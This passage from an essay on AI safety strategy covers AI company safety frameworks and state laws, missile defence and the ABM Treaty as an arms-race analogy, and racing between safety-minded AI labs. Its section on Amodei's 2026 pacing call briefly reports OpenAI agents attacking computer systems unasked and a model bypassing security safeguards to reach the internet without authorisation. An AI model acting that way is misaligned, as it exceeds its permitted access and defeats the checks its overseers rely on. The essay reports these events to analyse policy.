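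The experiments used hypothetical choices, and the nudge was a government policy rather than a company's promise. Neil Malhotra, Benoît Monin and Michael Tomz studied a situation closer to that of AI in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2019). They told voters, activists and government officials about companies' voluntary environmental programmes. Fairly modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek strict regulation, and the effect was strongest when every company in an industry took part. Several leading AI companies now have frameworks, so this study is the best experimental reason to take legitimization seriously.

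### What legislators took from the frameworks

In California, the frameworks first served as an argument for a law. In 2024 state senator Scott Wiener proposed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to write safety protocols, undergo annual audits and be able to shut their models down. It would also have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. When OpenAI opposed the bill, Wiener replied that the bill would require companies to do what they had already promised.

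Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting mainly that it covered only the largest and most expensive models. He warned that this could give the public a false sense of security, which is the legitimization argument applied to a law. If he had seen company frameworks as a substitute for the law, he might have objected that companies were already regulating themselves.

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, became law in 2025 and took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework and to report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. The framework must explain how the company sets capability thresholds and what safeguards it applies, a structure that Anthropic introduced in 2023. In the bill's findings, California's legislators noted that the leading developers already published frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of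 them disclosed enough. The text of the law supports the claim that voluntary frameworks helped to shape SB 53, though Anthropic has an obvious interest in making that claim.

The provisions that would have let the state stop a release did not become law. SB 53 has no equivalent of SB 1047's ban on unreasonably risky models, and legislators removed an audit requirement that was in an earlier draft. In New York, the version of the RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 banned the release of models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban and cut that maximum to $1 million. From January 2027, the act will require large developers to publish frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours.

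These laws require companies to publish their rules but let them decide most of the content. Anthropic abandoned its strongest promise less than two months after SB 53 took effect, and the law did not prevent this because it does not specify how much risk is acceptable. Anthropic also keeps a separate document for complying with such laws, so it can revise its voluntary policy as it chooses.

Illinois went further in July 2026 with SB 315, which will require large developers to have annual independent audits from 2028, the first such requirement in any state. California's legislators had dropped audits a year earlier, so a weaker law in one state did not prevent a stronger one in another. But Anthropic had already promised to commission an outside review of its procedures about once a year, so even the strictest of the three laws may just require what the most cautious company was already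 doing voluntarily.

### Substitution or preparation

The content of these laws fits both explanations. If frameworks lead to law, legislators will copy them, as California's did. The laws will require roughly what companies already do voluntarily if frameworks limit what legislators demand, and so far they mostly do. But companies lobbied hard against the stronger provisions, and governors worried about driving away a valuable industry. Either could explain why those provisions disappeared, even if no legislator found the frameworks reassuring.

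The slow progress in Washington is also ambiguous. Anthropic blames a political shift towards competitiveness and economic growth. An administration that sees safety rules as an obstacle does not need a company's framework as a reason to avoid them, so the frameworks probably contributed little, if anything, to the delay.

A framework can also help one strategy while hurting another. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) bases its case for federal law on five principles, including audits, evaluators who work inside AI companies and limits on how fast AI can improve itself. It presents Anthropic's voluntary actions as first steps towards these principles. It also calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable. If the essay persuades legislators, it could make regulation more likely and a halt less likely. Someone who wants strong federal rules might then see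 Anthropic's framework as useful preparation, while a PauseAI supporter could reasonably see it as interference.

Researchers could test the two explanations against what happens after a company changes its framework. If frameworks reassure legislators, then support for binding laws should have risen after Anthropic loosened its policy in February 2026, at least among legislators who knew about the change. If legislators mainly use frameworks as models, the looser policy should have led to weaker bills. Illinois passed its audit requirement five months later, which fits the first prediction better, but one law with many possible causes is very weak evidence.

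An experiment would be more informative. Researchers could tell one group of legislative staff about the companies' frameworks and tell a second group nothing, then ask both whether they support a bill that lets the state block dangerous models. To have a good chance of detecting a fall in support from 70% to 60%, they would need about 360 people in each group, probably from several states. A third group could also be told clearly that the frameworks are not enough, to test whether the wording that restored support for the carbon tax also works for AI law.

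## Missile defence and the ABM Treaty: protection that prompts more weapons

Missile defence can make an arms treaty less likely by alarming a rival, even if the country that builds it only wants to protect itself. This is *arms-race signalling*, where rivals take an action as a reason to speed up or build more, whatever its purpose. The United States and the Soviet Union faced this problem in the 1960s, when both were working on anti-ballistic missile (ABM) systems to shoot down incoming nuclear missiles. They agreed to limit these systems in the ABM Treaty of 1972, which lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002.

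### Why a defence looks like a second layer

A country can try to prevent a nuclear attack by threatening to retaliate (deterrence) and by agreeing to limit the weapons on both sides (arms control). Missile defence seems to add protection in case both fail. If a shield did not change the odds of deterrence and arms control working, even one that stopped only some missiles would save lives, and the main argument against it would be its cost. Soviet premier Alexei Kosygin took roughly this view in early 1967, when he said that defensive systems saved lives and did not cause the arms race.

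But deterrence depends on each side's confidence that it could retaliate after a surprise attack. Suppose Country B has 1,000 warheads, expects 200 to survive an attack by Country A, and thinks that is enough to deter A. Country A then builds a defence that B expects to stop 75% of incoming warheads, so B now expects only 50 to get through. To get 200 through, B needs 800 to survive the attack. If still only a fifth would survive, it has to own 4,000.

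A's defence has now damaged both of the other strategies. B can no longer accept a treaty that limits it to 1,000 warheads. Until B has built more warheads, it may also be tempted to fire early in a crisis, for fear of losing the ability to retaliate. A may not be better protected, either. If the defence in fact stops only 25% of warheads, 600 would now get through in B's retaliation, three times as many as before A built the defence.

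### McNamara on action and reaction

The US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, explained the problem to a "bemused" Kosygin over lunch at a summit in June 1967, according to the National Security Archive (2021). He made the argument publicly in San Francisco that September, saying that if the United States built a heavy ABM system, the Soviet Union would have a strong reason to add enough offensive weapons to cancel it out (University of Toronto Libraries' *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment*). He called this the "action-reaction phenomenon". Passages reprinted by the arms control analyst Michael Krepon in Arms Control Wonk's *Action, Reaction* (2014) show that McNamara thought even potential actions could prompt a reaction.

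McNamara had privately estimated that if the United States spent $10 billion on defences and the Soviets did nothing, a war that the United States started would kill 70 million Soviet citizens and 15 million Americans. The Soviets would therefore add weapons until they could again kill about 80 million Americans. The United States would then have to expand its own defences and offensive forces.

The United States was already reacting to Soviet defences in this way. By about the end of 1966, the Soviets had begun building an ABM system around Moscow and a second system elsewhere that might also have stopped missiles, according to a *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*. In case such defences spread nationwide, the United States sped up work on Poseidon, a submarine missile that could carry about ten warheads, each aimed at a different target. The Soviets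 never built a nationwide defence, but the United States deployed these multiple warheads, or MIRVs, anyway.

In his San Francisco address, reproduced on the website Atomic Archive as the *"Mutual Deterrence" Speech* (1967), McNamara said that US forces on alert carried more than 2,200 weapons. He thought 400 of them would destroy over a third of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry. To prevent that, a Soviet defence would have had to stop more than 80% of the weapons on alert. But McNamara believed in planning for the worst plausible case, and in 1962 he had advised President Kennedy to buy twice what any reasonable person would think necessary.

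In the same speech, McNamara announced that the United States would build a smaller ABM system, supposedly to defend against China. In *The Decision to Deploy the ABM* (1972), Halperin, who had worked for McNamara at the Pentagon, attributed this contradiction to bureaucratic and domestic politics. Military chiefs and senior members of Congress wanted a large system and McNamara wanted none, so President Johnson chose a compromise.

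Some people also hoped that a small missile defence system would make a treaty more likely. In Time's *The Missing Card*, an expert at the RAND Corporation argued that the United States needed an ABM programme to bargain with. But Paul Warnke, who later ran the US arms control agency, believed that weapons bought as bargaining chips would only lead the Soviets to buy comparable ones.

### Richardson's equations

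The British physicist Lewis Fry Richardson had put action and reaction into mathematical form between the world wars. If x and y are two countries' levels of arms, his model is

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

The left-hand sides are the rates at which x and y change over time. The coefficients k and l measure how strongly each country reacts to the other's arms, while a and b measure how strongly the burden of its own arms holds it back. The constants g and h are pressures to arm that do not depend on the other side's weapons, such as an old grievance or an influential defence industry.

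When all these numbers are positive, arms levels settle only if ab is greater than kl. The ratio kl/ab works like the factor m in the August 2007 example. If one country adds a unit of arms, the other reacts, and the first eventually adds another kl/ab units in response. Each round is smaller than the last if the ratio is below 1. Otherwise arms grow until something outside the model stops them.

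Let a = b = 0.5, k = l = 0.3 and g = h = 10. The ratio is 0.09 / 0.25 = 0.36, and both countries settle at 50, because 0.3 × 50 − 0.5 × 50 + 10 = 0. Now suppose l rises to 0.4, perhaps because the first country has built a missile defence, which makes each of its offensive missiles more threatening to the second. The levels become

x = (kh + bg) / (ab − kl) = 8 / 0.13 ≈ 62

y = (lg + ah) / (ab − kl) = 9 / 0.13 ≈ 69

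The second country adds 19 units. The first adds 12, although its own coefficients have not changed, because its rival is now better armed. If l rose above about 0.83, the arms levels would never stabilise.

### What the treaty limited

The two governments endorsed McNamara's reasoning in the preamble to the ABM Treaty, agreeing that limiting defences would be a "substantial factor in curbing the race in strategic offensive arms" ("The World and japan" Database's *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972)). The treaty banned nationwide defences and allowed each country two ABM sites, one to protect its capital and one to protect a field of long-range missiles. Each site could have up to 100 interceptors.

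Defending missiles is less threatening than defending cities, because B can still retaliate against A's cities if A protects only its missile silos. But the same radars and interceptors could be the start of a nationwide system, so the treaty also required the two sites to be at least 1,300 kilometres apart (Atomic Archive, *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*). In 1974 the two countries reduced the limit to one site each. The Soviets kept theirs around Moscow. The United States built one in North Dakota, but Congress voted to shut it in 1975 (Zarate and Sokolski 2009, *Nuclear Heuristics*).

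An Interim Agreement, which the U.S. Department of State (1972) submitted to President Nixon together with the treaty, limited the number of offensive missile launchers. It did not limit how many warheads each missile could carry. These are approximate official figures for the two countries' strategic forces:

| Date | US launchers | Soviet or Russian launchers | US warheads | Soviet or Russian warheads |
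|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 1967 | 1,710 | 750 | 4,500 | 1,000 |
| May 1972 | 1,710 | 2,360 | 5,700 | 2,500 |
| December 2001 | 1,240 | 1,140 | 5,900 | 5,500 |
| February 2018 | 650 | 530 | 1,350 | 1,440 |

The first two rows cover only missile launchers, including Soviet ones under construction in 1972. The last two also include bombers and use the counting rules of later treaties, so the rows are only roughly comparable.

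This history gives some support to both views of bargaining chips. The Senate approved a US ABM system in 1969 only because the vice president broke a tie, and three years later the government traded most of it away in the treaty. But the agreement did not cover MIRVs. The Soviets copied them, and both countries' warhead numbers rose for years while their launcher numbers stayed under the limits.

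### Wohlstetter's objection

The strategist Albert Wohlstetter thought the idea of an arms race was muddled. He reasoned that if exaggerated fear was driving the race, US forecasts of Soviet forces should have been too high and US spending on strategic weapons should have risen. He published evidence against both predictions in *Foreign Policy* in 1974 and extended it in a 1976 essay, which Zarate and Sokolski reprint.

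Wohlstetter collected 51 forecasts of Soviet missile and bomber numbers that US defence secretaries had given Congress between 1962 and 1972. The midpoint of the forecast range exceeded the true figure only twice, and the top of the range reached it only nine times. The forecasts of land-based missiles got worse during the 1960s, as officials kept expecting the Soviet build-up to level off.

The US strategic budget had also fallen, from $32.6 billion in 1952 to $7.7 billion in 1976 (in 1976 dollars). The total explosive power of US strategic weapons had peaked at about two and a half times its 1972 level. The number of offensive warheads grew by about half between 1960 and 1972, but the average warhead became much smaller.

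This is strong evidence against a runaway spiral that began with American overestimates, but weaker evidence against the idea that each side reacted to the other. That is partly because planners did not rely only on their main forecast, and a government that also plans for a larger threat can underestimate its rival on average and still buy more weapons than it needs. McNamara noted in a draft memorandum that the Soviets were deploying missiles faster than the previous year's intelligence estimate, but no faster than the "higher than expected" case on which the US programme was based.

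Two countries can react to each other's arms without both building up. In the first version of Richardson's example, if the United States starts at 80 and the Soviet Union at 10, US arms initially fall at a rate of 27 while Soviet arms rise at a rate of 29, even though both countries react equally strongly to each other. Harold Brown, President Carter's defence secretary, complained of the Soviets that "when we build, they build; when we cut, they build". That could describe a country that ignored its rival or one that was catching up. Richardson's model can fit either pattern, which also makes it hard to test.

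The main alternative explanation is that the Soviet build-up had domestic causes. A 1995 study for the Pentagon concluded that the Soviets responded to American advances in technology, but that the number of weapons owed more to a defence industry that needed steady production. Trachtenberg, Dodge and Payne (2021), in *The “Action-Reaction” Arms Race Narrative vs. Historical Realities*, cite this study in arguing that US restraint did not produce Soviet restraint. In Richardson's terms, they think h was large and l was small. If so, whether the US built a missile defence would have made little difference to arms control.

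Trachtenberg and colleagues work for a think tank that favours missile defence, and they relied partly on interviews with former officials who shared their view. Their claim about restraint also seems too broad, since neither country built a nationwide defence while the treaty was in force. But they do not deny that the two sides influenced each other. They quote an official Pentagon history in which Ernest May, John Steinbruner and Thomas Wolfe found "complex patterns of mutual influence" and rejected any single explanation, whether action and reaction, a Soviet master plan or the momentum of technology.

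Krepon, who supported arms control, reached a similar position. He thought that the two countries always competed, though not always in lockstep, and that they reacted to each other especially strongly when MIRVs and missile defences were maturing. Specialists with opposite views on policy therefore agree that the two powers influenced each other's choice of weapons, and that domestic politics and industry strongly affected how many they built. The specialists still disagree about how much a particular US decision changed what the Soviets did.

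### Withdrawal and the Russian response

The United States announced in December 2001 that it would leave the ABM Treaty, because it wanted defences against smaller states such as North Korea. The treaty ended on 13 June 2002 (Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems (ABM Treaty)*). The next day, Russia said it no longer considered itself bound by START II, an agreement that would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles. Russia's response is the most direct sign that the withdrawal hurt arms control, although START II had never entered into force and was already in trouble.

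Both countries' arsenals kept shrinking after the withdrawal. Three weeks before it, they had signed another treaty to reduce their deployed strategic warheads to 2,200 or fewer each. Russia reacted more in the kinds of weapons it developed than in their number. In March 2018 President Vladimir Putin presented several new weapons as Russia's answer to the US withdrawal and missile defences (TASS's *Russia makes rapid headway in making new strategic weapons*). They included a nuclear-powered cruise missile, an undersea drone that could cross oceans, and the Avangard, a gliding warhead that can change course in flight, according to the Arms Control Association's *New Russian Weapons Raise Arms Race Fears*.

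Several of these weapons were also hard to control by treaty, because treaties that count ordinary missiles and bombers do little to limit a nuclear-powered drone. Brookings' *Putin on the Nukes* listed four that appeared to fall outside the existing treaties, though Russia later accepted that New START, one of those treaties, covered the Avangard.

Putin had an obvious interest in blaming the United States, and his speech does not show what Russia would have built if the treaty had survived. The designs fit his explanation. His video, for example, showed a large new missile flying over the South Pole to avoid US defences. But in 2018 the United States had only 44 long-range interceptors, against more than 1,400 deployed Russian warheads. Even if every interceptor had destroyed a warhead, about 97% of a full Russian attack would have got through. If Russian planners were sincerely worried,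 they probably feared a surprise attack that left them few warheads, or a much larger defence that the United States might build later.

### Changing what a rival believes

In the example of Countries A and B, B built 3,000 extra warheads because of what it expected A's defence to do. A could have prevented some of that build-up by changing B's expectations, without giving up the defence. Reassuring words are rarely enough to change them. McNamara said the US system was for use against China, but a government that planned to attack the Soviet Union could have said the same. Similarly, any AI company can tell its rivals that it is building powerful models for the sake of safety.

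The ABM Treaty gave each side better evidence of whether the other was building a nationwide missile defence. Both countries promised not to interfere with the satellites that checked compliance. A nationwide defence needed huge radars that took years to build and were visible from space, so neither side could build one quickly or in secret. In 1983 the United States discovered a large Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, where the treaty did not allow it. The Soviet government admitted the violation in 1989 and agreed to dismantle the radar. The United States had found the radar early enough to have warning, but resolving the dispute took six years of argument.

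Agreed limits also reduce how much a cautious rival has to build. Suppose A can prove that its defence will never stop more than 20 warheads. To get 200 through, B needs 220 to survive, which requires a total of 1,100. B therefore has to add 100 warheads instead of 3,000.

A defence with such limits might even help arms control. If it protected A against an accidental launch or a small attack by a third country, A might accept deeper cuts in its own missiles. If it protected A's silos, A would need fewer missiles to be sure some survived, which was one reason Wohlstetter supported such a defence in 1969. In Richardson's example, if an agreement of this kind lowered both k and l from 0.3 to 0.2, each country would settle at about 33 instead of 50.

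## AI companies founded for safety and the race between them

Critics say three leading AI companies, DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, have alarmed their rivals much as a missile shield can. Their founders all said that advanced AI could be extremely dangerous, but decided to build it anyway, partly because they did not trust whoever else was likely to. The critics think each new company gave the others a reason to hurry, which made it harder for anyone to develop AI carefully.

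### Why the founders wanted to build AI

DeepMind started in London in 2010. One of its founders, Shane Legg, had written his doctoral thesis on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. Another, Demis Hassabis, has said he always imagined pausing as such systems got closer, so that the world's best mathematicians could examine them. The blogger Scott Alexander cited both men in a 2022 essay on Astral Codex Ten and guessed that DeepMind had hoped to gather the best researchers under cautious leaders, who could then check their work without having to race anyone.

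Google bought DeepMind in 2014, which worried the people who would found OpenAI a year later. Their emails became public through a lawsuit against the company by one of them, Elon Musk. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. He thought that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. A month later he proposed a laboratory that would try to create the first general AI and make safety a basic requirement, and Musk agreed.

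Later emails in the court filings show distrust among the founders. In September 2017 Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder, wrote that OpenAI existed partly to prevent an AI dictatorship. He noted that Musk feared Hassabis might create one, and objected that the control Musk wanted over OpenAI would give him the chance to do so himself.

In 2021, several OpenAI researchers left to found Anthropic. Their leader, Dario Amodei, later said in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* that they did not feel OpenAI's leadership was taking these issues seriously. So OpenAI and Anthropic were both founded by people who thought another AI company was unsafe.

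The 2015 emails are better evidence of motives than interviews founders gave after their companies succeeded. But the founders were also trying to recruit one another, and someone can sincerely fear AI while wanting to be the one who builds it. Even if we knew their motives, we would know little about whether founding the companies made AI safer.

### The case for a careful leader

Amodei calls Anthropic's strategy a "Race to the Top". By this he means using a successful, careful company to change how the rest of the industry behaves, rather than building safe AI before others can build unsafe AI. Such a company can publish safety methods for rivals to copy, show legislators that stricter rules are workable, and compete for staff. When people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they did so. He says that after a few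 have done this, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice.

Amodei has an obvious stake in that story, and outsiders cannot easily check it, though they can confirm that Anthropic's main rivals soon published safety frameworks too. In a June 2026 essay, Amodei also said that Anthropic had helped pass transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois. Other groups also campaigned for those laws, so it is hard to tell how much difference Anthropic's support made.

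The strategy works best for the company in the lead, but Amodei admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He thinks Anthropic's record justifies the strategy overall. Mowshowitz (2026) disagrees in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He argues that Anthropic encourages its rivals to copy its speed as well as its safety practices, and that those practices are far too weak to make up for the added speed. He also points out that, by Amodei's own account, a company in second place can still set an example.

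### How a new company can hurt the others

A new company can interfere with existing ones by hiring researchers they need and by leaving them less time to spend on safety. The clearest example is OpenAI's founding, which Alexander thinks probably started a race with DeepMind. If DeepMind planned to build a long lead and then pause, a well-funded rival made that plan less likely to work. By the break-even rule in the first section, OpenAI was worth adding only if its own chance of developing AI safely was high enough to make up for the reduction in DeepMind's chance.

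A company founded for safety can also attract money that might not otherwise have gone into AI. Anthropic had raised $580 million by the time Alexander wrote, and he says most of it came from rationalists and effective altruists who believed its promises about safety. These two overlapping communities had worried about AI for years. Their money probably mattered more then than it would now. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that by September 2026 Anthropic was describing a path to a valuation above $2 trillion. By then, investors did not need a safety argument to be interested.

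### Why the movement did not fight the companies

Alexander compared AI safety in 2022 to a world in which oil companies and environmental campaigners belonged to one friendly "fossil fuel community". Readers often asked him why people who feared AI did not oppose the companies building it, and he gave several reasons.

Alexander called the case for turning against AI companies "pretty slim". He argued that a campaign to shame them would mostly hurt those that could feel shame, which he took to be DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. If they slowed down, companies that cared less about safety, such as Facebook, would take the lead. American regulation could slow all of these companies, but not China. Safety advocates would also lose the benefits of a good relationship with the companies, which employed safety researchers and gave them access to the latest models. Some companies were also discussing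 a common policy on publishing dangerous results. Other AI researchers might come to see safety advocates the way Texas oilmen see environmentalists.

Using invented dates, Alexander asked whether it would be better for OpenAI to build superintelligence in 2040 or for Facebook to build it in 2044. The answer depends on how much the extra years would help. Suppose that at the earlier date a careless company would have a 0.40 chance of causing a catastrophe and a careful one a 0.20 chance, and that each further year of safety research cuts the remaining risk by 5%. After four years the careless company's chance is still 0.33, so the careful company is the better choice. The two risks are equal if the delay is about 13.5 years. Alexander acknowledged that the true gap might be thirty years, in which case the careless company's chance would be only 0.09.

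His argument also requires the careful companies to stay careful, but he wrote that it was "probably only a matter of time" before Anthropic started building the kind of technology it had warned about.

### Would similar companies have appeared anyway?

*A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative*, a 2026 post, claims that AI safety activity contributed to the founding of all three companies. The post gives no evidence for this, but Altman had provided some in 2023, when he wrote on Twitter that Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn about AI, had helped DeepMind get funding and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman was partly teasing Yudkowsky, who opposes what these companies do, but he was well placed to know why OpenAI started.

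Even if safety concerns helped start a company, someone else might have started a similar one soon afterwards. Google and Facebook both had large AI laboratories before OpenAI existed, and Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. Powerful language models would therefore probably have appeared eventually without the three safety-minded companies.

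The date is much less certain. Many companies not founded for safety now build such models, but most of them started or expanded after OpenAI's ChatGPT proved how popular the technology could be, so they are poor evidence of what companies would have done without it. Google already had its own chatbot when ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and it hurried to announce a public one within about ten weeks. OpenAI clearly made Google release a product sooner, but this does not show how much sooner, or whether Google's underlying research also sped up.

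Anthropic's effect is even harder to estimate, because a race was already under way when the company was founded. In 2022 it held back an early version of its chatbot, Claude, partly to avoid intensifying that race, and OpenAI released ChatGPT a few months later. This episode is evidence that Anthropic was willing to give up an advantage, and also that its restraint achieved little while a rival was ready to release its own chatbot.

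People usually say that AI would have arrived anyway to defend the companies, but if that is true, the companies can also claim less credit for any good they did. If an equally careful company would have taken Anthropic's place, Anthropic's founding made little difference either way. The founders' case depends on the more specific claim that AI would have arrived at about the same time but from less careful people. In his 2015 email, Altman assumed this about Google, which already owned DeepMind, a company with safety-minded founders.

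The 2026 list estimates about a 60% chance that AI safety work has done more good than harm so far, though its author could easily be persuaded otherwise. Nobody seems to have good enough evidence to be much more confident.

### An experiment with a two-person race

The argument that new companies make others less careful depends on people taking more risks when they have a rival to beat. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) studied this by having pairs of people race each other. Each round, both players chose either Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more right away. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round after that had a 20% chance of being the last.

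Unsafe choices increased a participant's own risk of a setback if they won or tied. Someone who always chose Unsafe faced the maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the treatment, and someone who chose it half the time faced half that risk.

Both predictions the researchers had registered in advance failed. Participants chose Unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 60% as when it was 90%. Their attitude to risk, measured in a separate task, did not predict their choices either.

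The researchers then looked for other patterns in the 2,888 choices that 338 participants made after the first round. These findings are exploratory, so they are more likely to be due to chance than a successful prediction would be. In the most detailed analysis, the odds that someone chose Unsafe were about 83% higher if their opponent had just done so. This would raise a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe to about 65%. The other analyses found a similar effect.

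The evidence about falling behind is weaker. When both people had just chosen Safe, each extra step of lead reduced the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 26%. That result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant when the analysis left out first-round choices (p = 0.113). The estimates also imply that, for people who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, each extra step of lead was associated with about 19% higher odds of choosing Unsafe again. The paper's title overstates the evidence about what happens to people who fall behind.

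Fernández Domingos and Han also built a mathematical model in which more profitable strategies spread through a population. The model reproduces the general pattern of choices, but it fits best when profit has very little influence on which strategies spread, so it adds little support.

If companies behave like these participants, one that cuts corners may lead its rivals to do the same. But each participant had only one opponent, so the experiment cannot show whether an additional competitor makes people less careful. Participants also risked only their own winnings, whereas an AI catastrophe could ruin every company at once. That shared danger could give rivals a reason to be more careful.

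### When two companies will slow down

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that care only about profit. Each company chooses how fast to improve its AI, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed), while safety research advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. A disaster can happen only while the more capable company is ahead of safety research, and it permanently ends both companies' profits.

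If A₁ and A₂ are the two companies' capabilities, the first earns profits at the rate

exp(αA₁ − βA₂)

where α is greater than β and both are positive. Its profits therefore rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's, but if both companies improve equally, both earn more.

When both race, their profits grow at the rate α − β until a disaster happens. When both keep level with safety research, profits grow at only g(α − β), but there is no risk. Suppose that the yearly risk of disaster while racing is a constant λ. From a tied start level with safety research, both companies do better by pacing themselves if

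λ > (1 − g)(α − β)

The right-hand side is the growth they give up. For example, let α − β be 0.10 and g be 0.4, so that profits grow by 10% a year in a race and 4% a year otherwise. The companies should then be willing to slow down if racing carries a yearly risk above about 6%. If they also discount future profits at 15% a year, the value of each company, as a multiple of its current yearly profit, is:

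| Yearly risk of disaster while racing | Value if both race | Value if both pace themselves |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 12.5 | 9.1 |
| 6% | 9.1 | 9.1 |
| 12% | 5.9 | 9.1 |

Companies may still race when both would be better off slowing down. Fudenberg and Koh looked for equilibria, which are pairs of strategies where neither company can do better by changing only its own. When the risk is low, the companies race. When it is moderate, racing and pacing are both equilibria, so the outcome depends on what each company expects the other to do. Racing stops being an equilibrium only when the risk is high.

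Pacing can last because a company that falls behind will race to catch up. If a company speeds up and its rival can see it, the company gains almost no lead and puts itself in danger. Racing can also last, because the danger depends on the more capable company. A company that is level with a racing rival would lose profits by slowing down without becoming any safer.

A company with a lead, however, can reduce the danger by pausing, which supports the founders' argument that a careful company should try to be in front. But in the model the leader's pause ends early if its rival catches up, so a company acting alone can pause no longer than its lead allows. Getting in front may also mean making AI more capable before safety research is ready.

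Pacing is easier to sustain when safety research is fast and companies care about the distant future. It would also be easier if they cared about harm to society as well as their own profits, which is another argument for companies with a safety mission. But the model has only two companies, and both know how large the risk is. In reality, one company might think the yearly risk was 3% and another 12%, and only the second would see a reason to slow down.

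Hidden progress makes pacing harder. AI companies often use new models internally before releasing them, so Fudenberg and Koh also considered rivals who learn about new capabilities only after a delay. In the example above, if a company secretly works at full speed for six months while its rival keeps to a speed of 0.4, it gains a lead equal to 3.6 months of full-speed work. If the rival notices after one month, the lead is only about 18 days. Companies that want to slow down together therefore need some way to see what the others are doing internally.

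### Amodei's call to slow down

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, he wrote, because it was increasingly helping to build its successors, a process called *recursive self-improvement*. He was also alarmed that a large group of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group could take over much of the internet.

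His plan had three parts. AI companies would give outside evaluators the same sort of access employees have, so that others could check whether the companies were keeping their promises. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with help from governments because some agreements between competitors raise legal problems. Democratic governments would also seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to giving evaluators this access whatever its rivals did.

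Anthropic made this proposal from a strong position. Karpf (2026) noted in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that it was winning the AI race at the time, although he saw this as a reason not to let its chief executive set the pace. Altman and Musk quickly said they agreed with Amodei, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. Hassabis also supported the idea. OpenAI promised to admit outside evaluators, as Huamani (2026) reported in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*, but some other technology executives rejected the suggestion that their companies could not ensure safety by themselves.

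This looks like the race to the top that Anthropic's founders had predicted, but OpenAI had other reasons to act. Days before Amodei's essay, it had published a statement supporting mandatory national safety requirements. In September it also delayed training its most powerful models, after one of them bypassed security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet (Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). OpenAI might have made the same decision even if Anthropic had been in third place.

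On 29 September six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a one-page accord at the White House that called for outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Basu said it made self-regulation the government's official response to recent safety failures. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". President Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. The same day, OpenAI announced products designed to make AI more capable and independent.

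Two months later Anthropic delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and moved more than 100 staff to safety work (Constantin, 2026, in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). It also promised to wait 14 days before using any new frontier model in research to make future models more capable, though Amodei recommends waiting 60 to 90 days. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) linked the difference to pressure from investors and competitors. Anthropic had gone public only 11 days before the announcement. Its lead gave it more influence over the industry but also meant it had more to lose by slowing down.

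Later that day Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published an essay proposing shared safety standards and limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. Leaders of both companies were now asking for restraint, but neither company had agreed to a pace that the other could enforce.

They might also need far more time than either company has offered. Amodei thinks even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, expects that making the risk very small would take many years, much longer than the United States' lead over China. He wants American companies to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to convince China that the United States is serious about an agreement. If that worked, the pause would have the opposite effect of arms-race signalling and give China a reason to slow down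 too.

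## How to model strategies that affect each other, with a worked example

Many of the claims in these cases are that one strategy hurts another. Someone choosing a strategy portfolio also needs to know how much it hurts, and whether pursuing both is still better than pursuing one. A model can show this if it assigns a value to each *set* of strategies rather than to each strategy separately.

Write f(S) for the value of pursuing the set S. Here the value is the chance that at least one strategy in the set reaches the goal. The value of pursuing nothing, f(none), need not be zero, since a government might pass a law that nobody campaigned for. The *interaction term* for two strategies A and B is

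f(AB) − f(A) − f(B) + f(none)

The last part is needed because f(A) and f(B) both include the chance of success with neither strategy, so subtracting both removes it twice. If the term is zero, the pair adds exactly the sum of what each strategy would add alone. If it is negative, the pair adds less than that, but adding B to A does harm only if f(AB) is lower than f(A).

### Three strategies and eight sets

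The following example is invented, and its numbers are not estimates of anything. A movement wants strong safeguards on the most powerful AI systems. It can work inside the companies (I), campaign for a law (L) or protest (P), and success by any one route would be enough. Pursued alone, the three have chances of 0.30, 0.20 and 0.05. They also affect one another:

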